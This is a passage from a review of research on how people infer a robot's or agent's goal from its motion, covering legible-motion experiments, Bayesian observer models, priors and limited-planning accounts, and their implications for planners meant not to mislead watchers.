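Kebüde and colleagues also watched how people show their own goals. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles 5 cm apart, both while an experimenter ignored them and while one watched, with the order varied. When watched, they had to make their choice as clear as possible through movement alone. They slowed down, taking 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and opened their hands earlier in the reach, but they rarely took a noticeably wider path. Two people in the pilot study who already knew the research on legible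 robots did exaggerate a lot. When 30 other people guessed the goals of a simulated robot hand, exaggeration made their guesses worse.

The most likely explanation for why exaggeration helps with a dot but hurts with a hand is that people expect the two to move differently. It is reasonable to guess that people expect a dot to move straight and smoothly. But an arm has an elbow, a wrist and a grip, and Dragan and Srinivasa admit that they don't know what people find predictable in an arm with seven joints. Dragan also reports that different people expected a complex robot to move in different ways. If this explanation is right, the model is wrong about how people expect the actor to move. A better cost function could fix that without giving up Bayes' rule, though each watcher might need a different cost function.

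A robot's goal is harder to infer from its motion when objects are crowded together. Even with only three goals in a row, Dragan and Srinivasa's planner moves straight to the middle one, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbor. On a crowded table, most objects have neighbors on several sides. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real robots reach for one of 5 well-spaced objects or one of 20 crowded ones. The robots paused along the way so that participants could rank their guesses. With both planners tested, the guesses were further from the true object when the objects were crowded.

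The two planners did about equally well with 5 objects. With 20, the new planner, which steered the hand away from other objects, did significantly better than the established one, so a tie in a simple scene is weak evidence of how planners compare in a crowded one. The study measured wrong guesses rather than comfort, but neither planner used the Bayesian observer, so it doesn't show how much clutter would hurt that model. When asked what would help, many participants wanted smoother movements without sharp turns, and many also wanted straight lines.

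### Working beside the robot

When people work with a robot instead of watching a video, researchers mostly measure time, effort and opinions. These reflect belief indirectly at best, because someone can act quickly on a wrong guess, or step out of a robot's way without guessing anything about its goal.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. As the robot fetched a colored cup, the participant had to work out which one it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. In the test order, two cups stood close together. The robot moved legibly, predictably or "functionally". Functional motion reached the cup and avoided collisions without regard to the observer. From a small set of functional paths, the researchers chose the one with the lowest legibility score.

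People identified the right cup 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. There was no difference when the cups stood far apart. People were by far the slowest with functional motion, and one participant said the robot "tricked me". The model was therefore useful for finding bad paths as well as good ones. But each trial was timed until the participant identified the correct cup, so the times don't distinguish people who were unsure from people who were confident about the wrong one.

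Total task time didn't differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some participants guessed the cup early but then lost part of the time they had gained by looking back at the robot to check. Apparently they were sure enough to start moving but not certain. A timing measure doesn't capture that difference, but a level limit depends on it. Ratings of safety and comfort were the same for both motions.

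Participants' descriptions of the movements were less reliable than their timing. Many rated the legible motion as the one they would have expected, and some wrongly claimed that the predictable motion had first headed toward the other cup. In an online follow-up, 16 people imagined the movement before seeing it, and they then chose the predictable version about 70 percent of the time. So asking people afterwards whether a robot moved as expected is a poor way to find out what they expected.

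#### Passing a robot in a hallway

A person walking toward a robot usually cares less about where it is going than about which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, September 2026) tested both kinds of signal in a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long. The 45 participants walked back and forth putting stickers on easels, and a robot came toward them on every trip. Each participant met five versions of the robot. One made its destination clear. A second signaled a passing side that the computer had picked at random, and a third chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take. A fourth, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side the pair were already drifting toward. The fifth didn't try to communicate.

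The researchers identified the moment in each encounter after which the robot and the person stayed on course to pass at least 0.8 m apart, and calculated how long this was before they were closest. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot signaled | Time before passing (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance | Rated competence (9-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
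| Side, Social Momentum | 1.63 | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| Side, adapted to the person | 1.16 | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| Side, picked at random | 1.22 | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.14 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4.62 |

Signaling a side worked much better than signaling the destination, and it also led people to change speed less abruptly. This makes sense because the robot always headed for the far end of the hallway, and participants presumably knew that after a trip or two. A legibility planner can produce motion that conveys the robot's goal correctly and clearly without giving people any information they need.

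None of this shows that people formed more accurate beliefs. A robot that moves aside early creates a safe gap even if the person hasn't thought about its intentions. Only one question, about whether participants could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, came close to asking about inference, and the answers didn't differ significantly between versions. The wording may partly explain this, because "where" could mean the end of the hallway. Goyal and colleagues call for future studies that directly measure what pedestrians infer.

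In the second experiment, 45 new participants listened to an audio passage and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. They met only Social Momentum, the adaptive version and the robot that signaled nothing. Participants no longer rated the three differently, but signaling still improved coordination, with safe gaps settled 2.35, 1.78 and 0.81 seconds before passing, respectively.

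The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's title that distraction modulates the effects of legible motion. The ratings differed significantly among attentive people but not among distracted ones, which doesn't show that the two groups differed from each other. When the researchers tested that directly, they found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any version on any measure. Their observer model represents inattention by what amounts to a lower β. The experiment can't confirm or refute this because it didn't measure belief.

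#### Noticing a mistake

Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people supervising a robot predicted its success or failure in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The 60 participants watched a robot arm put colored shapes into holes and pushed the arm toward the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong.

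The robot's record did matter. People missed 11 percent of necessary corrections when the robot usually failed and 3 percent when it usually succeeded. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the successful robot, 10 percent compared with 2 percent for the robot that usually failed. With only 10 people in each combination of record and motion, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of legibility. People also tended to step in late, with an average of between 4 and 16 percent of the path remaining for legible and predictable motion. By then, the goal is clear from almost any path.

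The effect was much larger when people had to judge what a robot had inferred about them. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used a joystick to steer a dot toward one of two nearby goals while a simulated robot inferred their goal and helped. Halfway there, the program paused and asked which goal the robot had inferred. With ordinary help along the shortest path, 54 percent of answers were right, barely above chance. With two strengths of legible help, 96 and 99 percent were right.

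These figures do concern beliefs, but participants knew which goal they wanted. Anyone who assumed that the robot had understood would name that goal, and would be right whenever it had. The study didn't test the harder case, in which the robot is confident but mistaken. The researchers warn that legible help could then make the robot's error more obvious to the user but also harder to override.

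## Which goals people consider and which they expect

A planner needs a list of goals that the watcher might attribute to the robot and a starting probability for each. Persiani and Hellström take the list as given, as most builders of such planners do. Builders usually start by treating all the goals as equally likely. But watchers can think of goals that aren't on the list. When a dot swung very wide, for example, they suspected it was heading for neither of its two goals. Watchers also expect some goals more than others before anything has moved.

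### Movement as its own goal

Schachner and Carey (*Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, 2013) showed 128 adults an animated character, Tim, who jumped, slid to one side and back, then jumped again and slid to the other side and back. For 26 of them, the scene also contained colored balls and boxes, so Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by color, and all 26 said he intended to do this. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said Tim simply intended to move that way. Another 33 named an external goal, often involving something they couldn't see, such as an object overhead or an obstacle he was trying to look past. Only four said he had no intention or that they didn't know what it was.

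People with no idea what Tim wanted might have described his movements just to give an answer. Schachner and Carey checked this by also asking what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could know. Most people said he had no secret or that they didn't know, and none offered the movements as the secret. People who thought the movement was the goal expected the left-right pattern to continue in 36 of 43 cases, compared with 15 of 26 among those who had seen the same empty scene but named an external goal. When Tim slept while a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 people thought moving was his goal.

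The third experiment is closest to a robot's situation because the obvious goal was visible. Tim held a star near a box with a star on it. When he jumped straight toward the box, nobody thought jumping was his goal. When he also jumped away from it, between 33 and 43 percent did. Whether he reversed direction once or four times made no clear difference. Between 40 and 53 percent still named an external goal, but not always the obvious one. Some thought Tim was teasing the box or showing off his star.

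Schachner and Carey explain these results as ordinary Bayesian inference over a longer list of goals that includes movement for its own sake. Someone might want to perform any of countless patterns of movement, so each pattern has a tiny prior probability, though together they can account for any movement. Someone who wants a cup will probably take one of a few efficient paths, so an efficient path is strong evidence that they want the cup. Observers therefore infer that the movement itself is the goal only when it is a poor way of getting anything in sight.

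The change can be abrupt. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the person watching the two cups starts with a probability of 0.02 that the robot is just moving for its own sake, and divides the rest equally between the cups. If the robot is just moving, she considers every path equally likely, and each has one hundredth of the probability that the best path to a cup has when the robot wants that cup. After the wide swing from the earlier example, her probability that the robot is just moving is 0.001. It rises to 0.13 if the hand also waves about for an extra meter, and to 0.96 if it does so for two. An observer model that includes only the two cups gives cup A a probability of 0.88 in all three cases, so the planner remains honest under its model.

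Sreedharan and colleagues include an extra hypothesis that the robot is following some model the watcher hasn't thought of, which would cover this case. Schachner and Carey's results are good evidence that an observer model needs something like it. But a single catch-all hypothesis doesn't specify what the watcher believes instead, and that affects what she expects next. If she thinks the robot is dancing, she will expect it to keep dancing. Or she might think it is copying someone. According to *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, seeing a person repeat someone else's inefficient movements can suggest that imitation is the goal.

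However, Tim had eyes and a human name, and the text participants read called him "he". People watching a robot arm may be quicker to suspect that it is malfunctioning than that it wants to dance.

### Where the candidates come from

Nobody can compare every goal an actor might have. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose that people think of a few goals suggested by what they see, then discard those that would make the actor's behavior irrational. The second step applies inverse planning only to the goals that have already come to mind.

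They tested this with a game in which an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. If the actor puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", the word "pink" may come to mind. If the actor then puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone who wanted to spell it would have no reason to bury the "p".

Each of 100 participants watched 8 of 16 such scenarios. The blocks available in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The videos paused at several points so that participants could type in guesses and remove old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divided the probability equally among each person's current guesses, averaged across participants, and compared the result with three models. The first performs exact Bayesian inference over all the words. The second only completes partly built words. Their own model also completes words, then tests them by inverse planning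 and keeps a limited number.

The researchers measured the overlap between people's guesses and each model's probabilities, where 1 means they are identical. Their own model did slightly better than its rivals. It scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many words it kept, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for completing words without inverse planning. Two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44 with each other.

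Scenarios designed to separate the explanations give clearer evidence. When some of the words that came to mind would have made the actor's moves irrational, people were considerably more accurate than the model that only completed words, so they must have been considering the actor's plan. In other scenarios, the first moves suggested words that the actor didn't intend, and people were slow to give them up. In one, they held on to "atom" and "custom" after a misleading start. Exact inference spread the early probabilities much more widely.

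Filtering may be less common than the results of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. They excluded 139 of 800 sets of answers because the participant had added guesses without ever removing any, which they took as a failure to follow the instructions, but some of these participants may just not have been filtering.

The version of the model that kept only two words best matched both people's average guesses and how much those guesses varied. This is a problem for an honest planner, because a watcher with only a couple of goals in mind may not be considering the true one. Suppose the robot reaches between the two cups for a sugar bowl behind them. The planner includes the bowl among the possible goals and calculates a high probability for it. If the watcher has thought only of the cups, all of her belief is on false goals until something brings the bowl to mind. Moving more clearly toward the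 bowl might bring it to mind, but the usual formula can't predict when.

Roboticists have begun to work without fixed lists of goals, mainly for the reverse problem of inferring what a human wants. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a kitchen robot uses a language model to propose dishes that fit what the person has said and done so far, and to revise them as the cooking goes on. A planner could perhaps use the same method to guess which goals an observer will think of, though Ghose and colleagues didn't test this.

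The word game also provides some evidence about priors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based their prior on how often words occur in English, but the raw frequencies fitted people's guesses poorly. A flattened version, which gave common words less of an advantage, fitted them much better. A planner that sets the watcher's prior by counting how often each goal occurs might likewise give common goals too much weight.

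### Easy goals start ahead

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) measured people's expectations directly with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box around a small maze to a target. The researchers recruited 100 people online and excluded five for abnormal behavior when solving the puzzles. Each person first tried to solve 23 puzzles, 9 of which were impossible. Participants then saw the same mazes with two possible targets and judged which one another player was aiming for, on a six-point scale from very confident in one to very confident in the other. The researchers converted these answers to numbers from 0 to 1.

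In 20 cases, the player hadn't moved yet, but people still favored some targets over others. When only one target was reachable, 61 percent of answers favored it. This seems to have been part of a more general tendency to favor easy targets, because people leaned toward the easier one to the same degree whether or not the harder one was reachable.

Zhang and colleagues describe this preference with a simple easiness prior:

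P(goal A) = difficulty of B / (difficulty of A + difficulty of B)

The difficulty of a target is 5 plus the number of moves in the shortest solution. An unreachable target has the same difficulty as the hardest reachable one. If A takes 5 moves and B takes 15, their difficulties are 10 and 20, so A's prior probability is 0.67. Across the 20 cases, the correlation between this prior and people's average answers was 0.91.

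Any preference for easy goals has to come from the prior, because a goal's distance from the start cancels out of the extra-cost formula.

### A neutral move that changes people's minds

In another 40 cases, participants saw the player make two forced moves and then a third where the player had a choice. The cases formed 20 pairs. In some pairs, the third move went in different directions, and in the rest it was the same but followed a short pause in one case and a long pause in the other. The table shows participants' average confidence in one of the two targets.

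| What differed within the pair | Target rated | Before any move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The reachable one | 0.56 | 0.81 if toward it, 0.24 if toward the other |
| Pause, with one target easier | The easier one | 0.69 | 0.86 after a short pause, 0.75 after a long one |
| Pause, with two good routes to one target | The one with a single good route | 0.50 | 0.58 after a short pause, 0.56 after a long one |

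When the direction of the move was informative, people followed it, and whether a target was reachable made little further difference. The results in the other two rows are more surprising, because Zhang and colleagues designed those moves to be uninformative. A standard model of an actor who plans the whole route optimally treats them as equally likely under both goals. It therefore predicts no change in people's confidence, but their confidence rose in every case.

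Two things may explain why the moves counted as evidence. A player with a hard target may not find the right move, while a player with an easy one nearly always will, so the right move points to the easy target. And if there are two good routes to a target, a player who wants it will take the one shown only some of the time, which makes that move weaker evidence for the target.

Zhang and colleagues' data suggest a problem for honest planners, though the study wasn't about them. Suppose the hard goal is the true one. With equal priors and optimal planning, the modeled observer gives the false, easy goal a probability of 0.5 both before and after the move. Judging by these averages, real people would start at 0.69 and go up to 0.86 after a short pause or 0.75 after a long one. A move that is neutral under the model would therefore strengthen a false belief that people already held.

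This is an inference from the ratings, since participants never learned which goal was true. If it is right, correcting the prior isn't enough, because the modeled observer would then start at 0.69 and stay there. Limiting only the belief produced by the movement doesn't help either, because under the model the movement produces no false belief, while in people it adds 0.17 or 0.06. The planner may also have no better move, since the one that misleads people can be the correct first step toward the hard goal.

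Robots may make this worse by acting quickly. When participants solved these puzzles themselves, they paused for an average of 2.84 seconds with the easy target and 7.75 seconds with the hard one, so they reasonably took a quick move as a sign of an easy goal. But a computer might plan either route in a few milliseconds. A robot with a hard goal would probably mislead people less if it waited before moving, although even after a long pause, participants were surer of the easy goal than they had been at the start. When there were two good routes to one target, participants' own pauses were similar (5.94 and 6.83 seconds), and the length of someone else's pause hardly affected their judgments.

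#### What the models say about Bayes' rule

Zhang and colleagues see their results as support for a Bayesian account, with good reason. They compared every combination of three priors and five likelihoods with people's judgments. The best match used the easiness prior and a simulated player who plans step by step instead of working out the whole route in advance. The choice of likelihood affected the fit a lot, and the choice of prior only a little. The likelihood that assumed optimal planning did much worse than the others. The study therefore counts against equal priors and optimal planning, but not against Bayes' rule.

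The best model did not use pauses. Including them improved predictions when one target was easier but made them slightly worse overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may look at actions first and consider other evidence only if the actions are inconclusive. That could be a real departure from Bayes' rule, which uses all the evidence every time, but they leave this idea for future work.

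The simulated player is also an imperfect model of a person, since it took about 36 steps on average to recognize an impossible puzzle, while people took about 15. And participants had just solved the same mazes, so they knew which targets were easy, whereas someone watching a robot has to guess what is easy for it.

### How much an expectation counts against the movement

Expectations also come from experience with a particular actor. In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) tested how these expectations combine with the evidence from a movement, in four experiments with 30 people each. In the first, participants watched a hand begin to lift, rotate or transport an object and said which it was doing. The videos stopped 1,480, 1,560 or 1,640 milliseconds after the movement began. Between these videos, participants saw blocks of nearly complete ones in which one of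 the three actions occurred 55 percent of the time, so they came to expect it.

With the shortest videos, people recognized the expected action 57.2 percent of the time and other actions 38.3 percent. With the longest videos, which showed 160 milliseconds more movement, the figures were 95.5 and 91.3 percent, and the difference was no longer significant.

Chambon and colleagues conclude that people rely more on their expectations when they see less. This is what Bayes' rule predicts, and it doesn't require people to give their prior less weight as the evidence improves. A prior shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, which makes a big difference to a percentage near 50 and a small one near 100. In log-odds, the gap between the expected and unexpected actions was 0.77 for the shortest videos and 0.70 for the longest. (It was only 0.32 for the middle length, so this is a rough check.)

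Expectations mattered more when the goal was further removed from the movement. In the fourth experiment, two players took turns arranging objects, and participants learned to expect the second player to cooperate or defect as the first had. Even with the longest videos, participants were right 97.2 percent of the time when the second player behaved as expected and 80.2 percent when she didn't. Before they learned what to expect, the gap was only about four points. People could similarly misread a robot they work with when it departs from its usual behavior, even if its movements are easy to see.

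Later findings conflict on whether expectations still matter once the movement is clear. In *Contextual Priors Shape Action Understanding*, Bianco, Finisguerra and Urgesi (2024) had 73 people watch a child reach for an apple or a glass, either to eat or drink or to offer it to someone. At first, the color of the dish or tablecloth matched one of the intentions 80 percent of the time. Nobody told participants this, and the color was no longer informative in the later test. It still affected their judgments, even when the child's grip made the intention clear. *Age-related differences in the weighting of kinematic and contextual information* also reports that context influenced predictions when the movement had become more reliable. But Bianco and colleagues cite an experiment by Koul and colleagues in which people ignored their expectations as soon as the movement was informative enough. The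 fixed shift in log-odds may explain part of the conflict, since it is hard to detect when nearly all answers are correct.

In competition, expectations may even be a better guide than the opponent's movements. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026) recorded 76 people playing 300 games of rock-paper-scissors each. Players won more often when their choices fitted a model that learns from past wins and losses, and less often when they fitted the best reply to the opponent's wrist movements. However, those movements gave only weak clues, and an opponent has reason to hide them, unlike a robot designed to be understood.

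A planner that assumes equal priors can easily get the two-cup example wrong. If the robot usually fetches cup B, the watcher may start with a probability of 0.8 for B. The wide reach toward cup A then lowers that probability to 0.35, rather than the 0.12 reached from equal priors, which breaks a level limit of 0.25 but not the rank limit. If she starts at 0.9, the reach lowers it only to 0.55 and breaks both limits. To bring the probability down to 0.25, the extra path length for B would have to exceed that for A by 0.50 m in the first case and 0.66 m in the second, instead of the 0.4 m in the example.

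## How people expect others to plan

A planner with the right list of goals and the right priors can still misjudge what a person watching the robot will infer, because it also has to predict how she expects a robot with each goal to behave. The extra-cost formula compares the robot's movement with the best plan for each goal, so it assumes she knows all those plans. Knowing them is easy with two cups on a table, where the best plan for each is a straight reach, but much harder when the robot has several things to fetch and can get each one from several places.

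### What it takes to know every best plan

Suppose a robot is packing a lunch box with a drink, a sandwich, a piece of fruit and a napkin, in that order, and there are three of each around the kitchen. It can pick any of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, each with its own route. A fifth item raises the number to 243. If the robot can collect the original four items in any order, there are 1,944 routes. A watcher considering five possible lunches needs to find the shortest route for each, and to find it again every time the robot moves. Algorithms can find the shortest route without listing them all, but someone glancing at the robot probably can't.

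Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, call this a cognitively implausible burden. In their maze, an agent collects keys to reach one of three gems. A standard method for computing the best action in every situation examined 250,000 states of the maze and still couldn't tell the three goals apart. Their own method, which assumes that the agent plans only a little way ahead, examined about 2,100. This compares two computer programs, so it isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows how much work an observer saves by not expecting perfect plans.

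Expecting short-sighted plans makes inference manageable only for an observer who considers few goals, as most people seem to. In their later word-game study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the computation required as the number of goals times the agent's planning budget times the number of steps. With 5 goals, a budget of 38 states and 20 steps, the observer examines at most 3,800 states. If the goals are instead the 807 words that one of their block sets could spell, the maximum is about 613,000.

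### When the watcher misses a plan

Nakahashi and Yamada begin with an example in which one overlooked plan is enough to change the inferred goal. A robot wants to go through either an orange door or a green one. Each door needs a key of its own color, assembled from three kinds of parts scattered around the room. In the first version, the robot ignores a convenient set of parts for the orange key, so it presumably wants the green door. In the second version, there is again a shorter route to making the orange key than the one the robot seems to be taking, but it is one of many. The standard model still favors green, while people, according to Nakahashi and Yamada, often say orange. They offer this as an intuition and don't report any responses to the example.

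Some invented distances show how this could happen. The robot has walked 6 squares and needs 10 more to finish the green key and reach the green door, for a total of 16, which is the shortest possible. Going to the orange door instead would take 7 more squares, for a total of 13, but the robot could have done it in 10 by starting with other parts. The extra distance is 0 squares for green and 3 for orange, so with equal priors and a β of 1 per square, the model gives green a probability of 0.95. A watcher who missed the 10-square route thinks 13 is the shortest possible total for orange, so she sees no extra distance for either door and considers them equally likely. If she also favors the plan with less left to do, she will say orange. A robot heading for the green door would then easily meet a level limit of 0.25 even though she expects it at the wrong door.

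#### Nine collecting tasks

The experiment used a similar game, in which an agent on a grid collected parts to make a product, always in the order square, triangle, small rectangle, circle. Each product needed two to four of these parts, and the map held several copies of the same part. The 47 valid participants, all in Japan, saw the agent's path so far and four candidate products. They picked the most likely product and rated all four on a seven-point scale.

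In the paper's example task, the product has four parts and the agent has collected two. It still needs a small rectangle and a circle, each available in two colors, so four products are possible. To judge each one, a standard observer has to consider every combination of copies the agent could have collected from the start, including those it walked past. If another square would have been a better start for some product, the agent's path counts against that product, even when its last two parts are now right next to the agent.

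Nakahashi and Yamada's alternative model gives more weight to the nearby parts of a plan. The standard model uses the probability of the observed steps under each plan. The alternative instead uses the probability that someone who had seen the steps would predict that plan, which is higher when less of the plan remains. This is backwards as a description of an actor, because it implies that the actions come first and the plan follows from them. Nakahashi and Yamada accept that it is unintuitive, but they mean it as a description of an observer who can't go through all the plans and considers the few that are easy to foresee.

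Across the 36 average ratings, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.765 for the standard model and 0.916 for the alternative. The standard model also fitted worse when the agent had more parts left to collect (the correlation between fit and parts remaining was −0.714), while the alternative's fit did not decline. One would expect this pattern if people lose track of plans as the number of choices grows. But only three of the nine tasks left more than one part to collect, so the trend depends heavily on those three, and each task's correlation is based on only four average ratings.

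The gap between 0.765 and 0.916 also isn't typical of everyday scenes, because Nakahashi and Yamada arranged the parts and paths so that the two models would favor different products. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it exaggerates how often their predictions differ. A planner's own search may still lead it to cases where they differ.

People also differed, and some matched the standard model better than the alternative, apparently because they could keep track of the plans. On average, the standard model's correlation with a person's ratings was 0.513, compared with 0.738 for the alternative when the strength of its bias was fitted separately for each person. Some improvement was inevitable because the researchers chose the best of eleven strengths for each person. With 47 people and one invented game, the study is too small to show how common each kind of observer is.

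### An actor who plans only a few steps ahead

A watcher who has missed nothing can also conclude "orange" if she thinks the robot missed the shorter route. The 2020 model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describes such an actor. It searches for a plan until it reaches a limit, then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found. When that plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, it plans again from wherever it is. A rough estimate of the distance to the goal guides the search, which is slightly random. This actor can walk toward a gem, discover a locked door and go back for a key. It can also fail permanently, because each key opens only one door and it may use its only key on the wrong one.

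The usual Boltzmann-rational actor makes mistakes too, but it makes them one step at a time, through a fresh, slightly random choice at each step. A single step back reduces its expected reward only a little, since it can return with one step forward. In the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested, a reward loses 10 percent of its value with each step of delay. An actor in a corridor, ten steps from its goal, then steps backward with a probability of about 0.4 at the setting they used for these comparisons. Suppose the yellow gem is ten steps to the right and the blue gem ten steps to the left. Each step to the left favors blue over yellow by a factor of only about 1.4, so an agent that walks toward yellow and then retraces its steps is almost ordinary under this model, while to a person it looks as if the agent has realized something.

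In the limited-planning model, most of the randomness is in how the actor plans. The actor then follows its plan, so if it wants the yellow gem, it has little reason to turn around. If it wants the blue gem, it may turn around because it noticed only at the door that it needs a second key. Turning around is therefore strong evidence that the actor wants the blue gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared both models with people in a pilot study of 8 participants, who judged the agent's goal every six steps on ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation with people's average judgments was 0.89 for the limited-planning model and 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. On a path where the agent goes back for a second key, people switched their guess from yellow to blue when it turned around. The limited-planning model did too (0.99), while the Boltzmann model kept favoring yellow (0.80).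 Eight people are too few to make the exact figures reliable, but the Boltzmann model's mistake about turning back follows from its mathematics.

#### The extra-cost formula on the same paths

The supplement to the same paper tests a version of the extra-cost formula on four paths with backtracking or failure. The formula was overconfident at first and then slow to recover, because the cancellation described earlier makes the modeled belief depend only on the agent's current position. If the agent in the corridor walks six squares toward yellow and then two squares back, with a β of 0.25 per square and equal priors, the formula gives yellow a probability of 0.95 at the turning point and 0.88 two squares later. The probability doesn't return to 0.5 until the agent is back where it started. If a robot that wants yellow backs away to get around an obstacle, the formula would predict that people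 watching still believe it wants yellow for several steps after they have decided on blue.

The formula does worse when the agent fails, because it assumes that every goal can still be reached. On one path, an agent that wanted the blue gem used up its key and could no longer reach any gem. The formula then gave all three gems equal probability, although it had previously ruled one of them out. On another path, the formula inferred that the agent wanted the only gem still within reach, but the agent had wanted a different one.

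The formula is still very good at finding the goals of efficient agents. In tests on the best possible paths through the same kind of maze, it never ranked another gem above the true one, while the limited-planning model did so in 20 to 27 percent of cases. For an honest planner, though, it matters more that a model matches people's judgments than that it finds the true goal.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

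Alanqary and colleagues, a group with several of the same researchers, tested the idea with more people. In their model, the actor can confuse similar goals, fail to look far enough ahead, or make a mistake while carrying out a good plan. They compared a model that included all the relevant mistakes with versions that each left one out, and with the Boltzmann model.

The first experiment used 16 paths through mazes with gems, keys and doors. Some were efficient, and the others contained slips, detours to fetch a forgotten key or irreversible failures. The researchers recruited 20 people and analyzed the answers of 18. At each pause, participants selected the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the goal. The goals were too simple to confuse, so the full model here included only mistaken plans and actions. Its answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.87, the highest of any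 model.

In one of the failures, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors. It spends its key on the first door without collecting the two other keys, and locks itself out. People recognized the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though the agent could no longer reach the gem. At that moment, the Boltzmann model's estimate shifted from red toward yellow, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

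In that case people were right and the model was wrong, which would only make an honest planner too cautious. The same error can also be dangerous. If a robot wants the yellow gem and opens the first door for some unrelated reason, the modeled observer becomes more confident that it wants yellow, and the robot passes both limits. Judging by this experiment, though, real watchers would conclude that the robot wanted the red gem and had gone about getting it badly.

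In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words that participants knew in advance. The researchers analyzed data from 27 of the 32 participants, each of whom saw 10 of 16 sequences. When the agent had stacked "paer", participants already thought it was spelling "pear", and they still thought so when it fixed the order. The Boltzmann model favored words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model, which now included all three kinds of mistake, again had the highest overall correlation (0.86).

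It wasn't the best model for every kind of path. In the maze, simpler models did slightly better on slips alone. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on badly planned sequences, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves. A planner can perhaps keep the simpler model for a robot whose mistakes can be undone this quickly.

The study's design makes the agreement look a little better than it might be elsewhere. The researchers built the sequences to contain the mistakes that their model describes, and they fitted each model's settings to the answers, although the full model kept its advantage under most settings. They also paid participants more for putting probability on the true goal and excluded some who scored too low, so the sample leans toward careful and accurate people. Participants could only select goals, not give odds, so we can't tell much from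 the averages about how sure any one of them was.

People could infer an agent's goal despite a mistake without understanding the mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked afterwards whether the agent had made a mistake, people noticed 81 percent of mistakes in the mazes and 70 percent with the blocks. But with the blocks, they correctly identified slips as slips only 20 percent of the time.

### A limited actor or a limited observer

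Two accounts of the watcher fit these experiments. In the first, she correctly applies Bayes' rule to a limited actor, who looks a few steps ahead and sometimes gets stuck. In the second, she can't work through all the plans for all the goals herself, so she goes by the few that come to mind. The watcher of the two doors says orange under either account, because she thinks the robot missed the shorter route in the first and because she missed it herself in the second.

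The locked-out agent is good evidence that people can attribute bad planning to others, since everything the agent had overlooked was visible on the screen. Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban results, which favored an actor who plans step by step, also fit this account. The account is also compatible with the finding that people expect others to choose more rationally between gambles than they do, because a gamble's payoffs are all visible and there is no plan to search for. The actor may also not be planning at all. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, point out that people often act from habit, repeating what has brought rewards before, and that an observer who always looks for an efficient plan would misread them.

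Nakahashi and Yamada prefer the second account. They argue that working out a plan from someone's actions is generally harder than making one, so observers will often fall behind the people they watch. But their main trend isn't enough to show this, because an actor with more parts left to collect also has more to overlook.

Pöppel and Kopp (2018), in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind for Explaining Behavior*, describe how an observer with limited computing capacity could interpret an actor's behavior. The observer starts by assuming that the actor is competent and knows its surroundings. Each action adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to a running total of surprise. When the total passes a threshold, the observer switches to whichever set of assumptions makes the behavior least surprising. This method inferred more from people's routes through mazes than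 a full Bayesian model did, with less computation. The data were the routes, not anyone's judgments of them, so the result supports the method as engineering but doesn't show whether people use it. If they do, someone watching a robot might keep the same assumptions through several slightly odd actions, then change them after one more.

The most recent evidence indicates that people can sometimes take whole plans into account. Shah and colleagues' model, which predicted judgments about block-building well, works with complete plans. To choose between two goals or two first moves, it compares only the best plan for each, which takes far less computation than weighing every plan. Shah and colleagues say their model specifies the problem people solve but not how they solve it, so its success is compatible with a limited observer who uses good shortcuts.

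#### An experiment that could separate them

An experimenter could show people the key-and-door scene and vary two things. Some participants would see the shortest route to each door drawn on the map and know that the robot can't see the drawing. Some would learn that the robot always computes the shortest route before it moves. If people's judgments have a single cause, the two accounts predict different answers.

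| What participants get | If they assume a limited actor | If they are limited observers |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Orange | Orange |
| Shortest routes drawn on the map | Orange | Green |
| Told that the robot plans perfectly | Green | Orange |
| Both | Green | Green |

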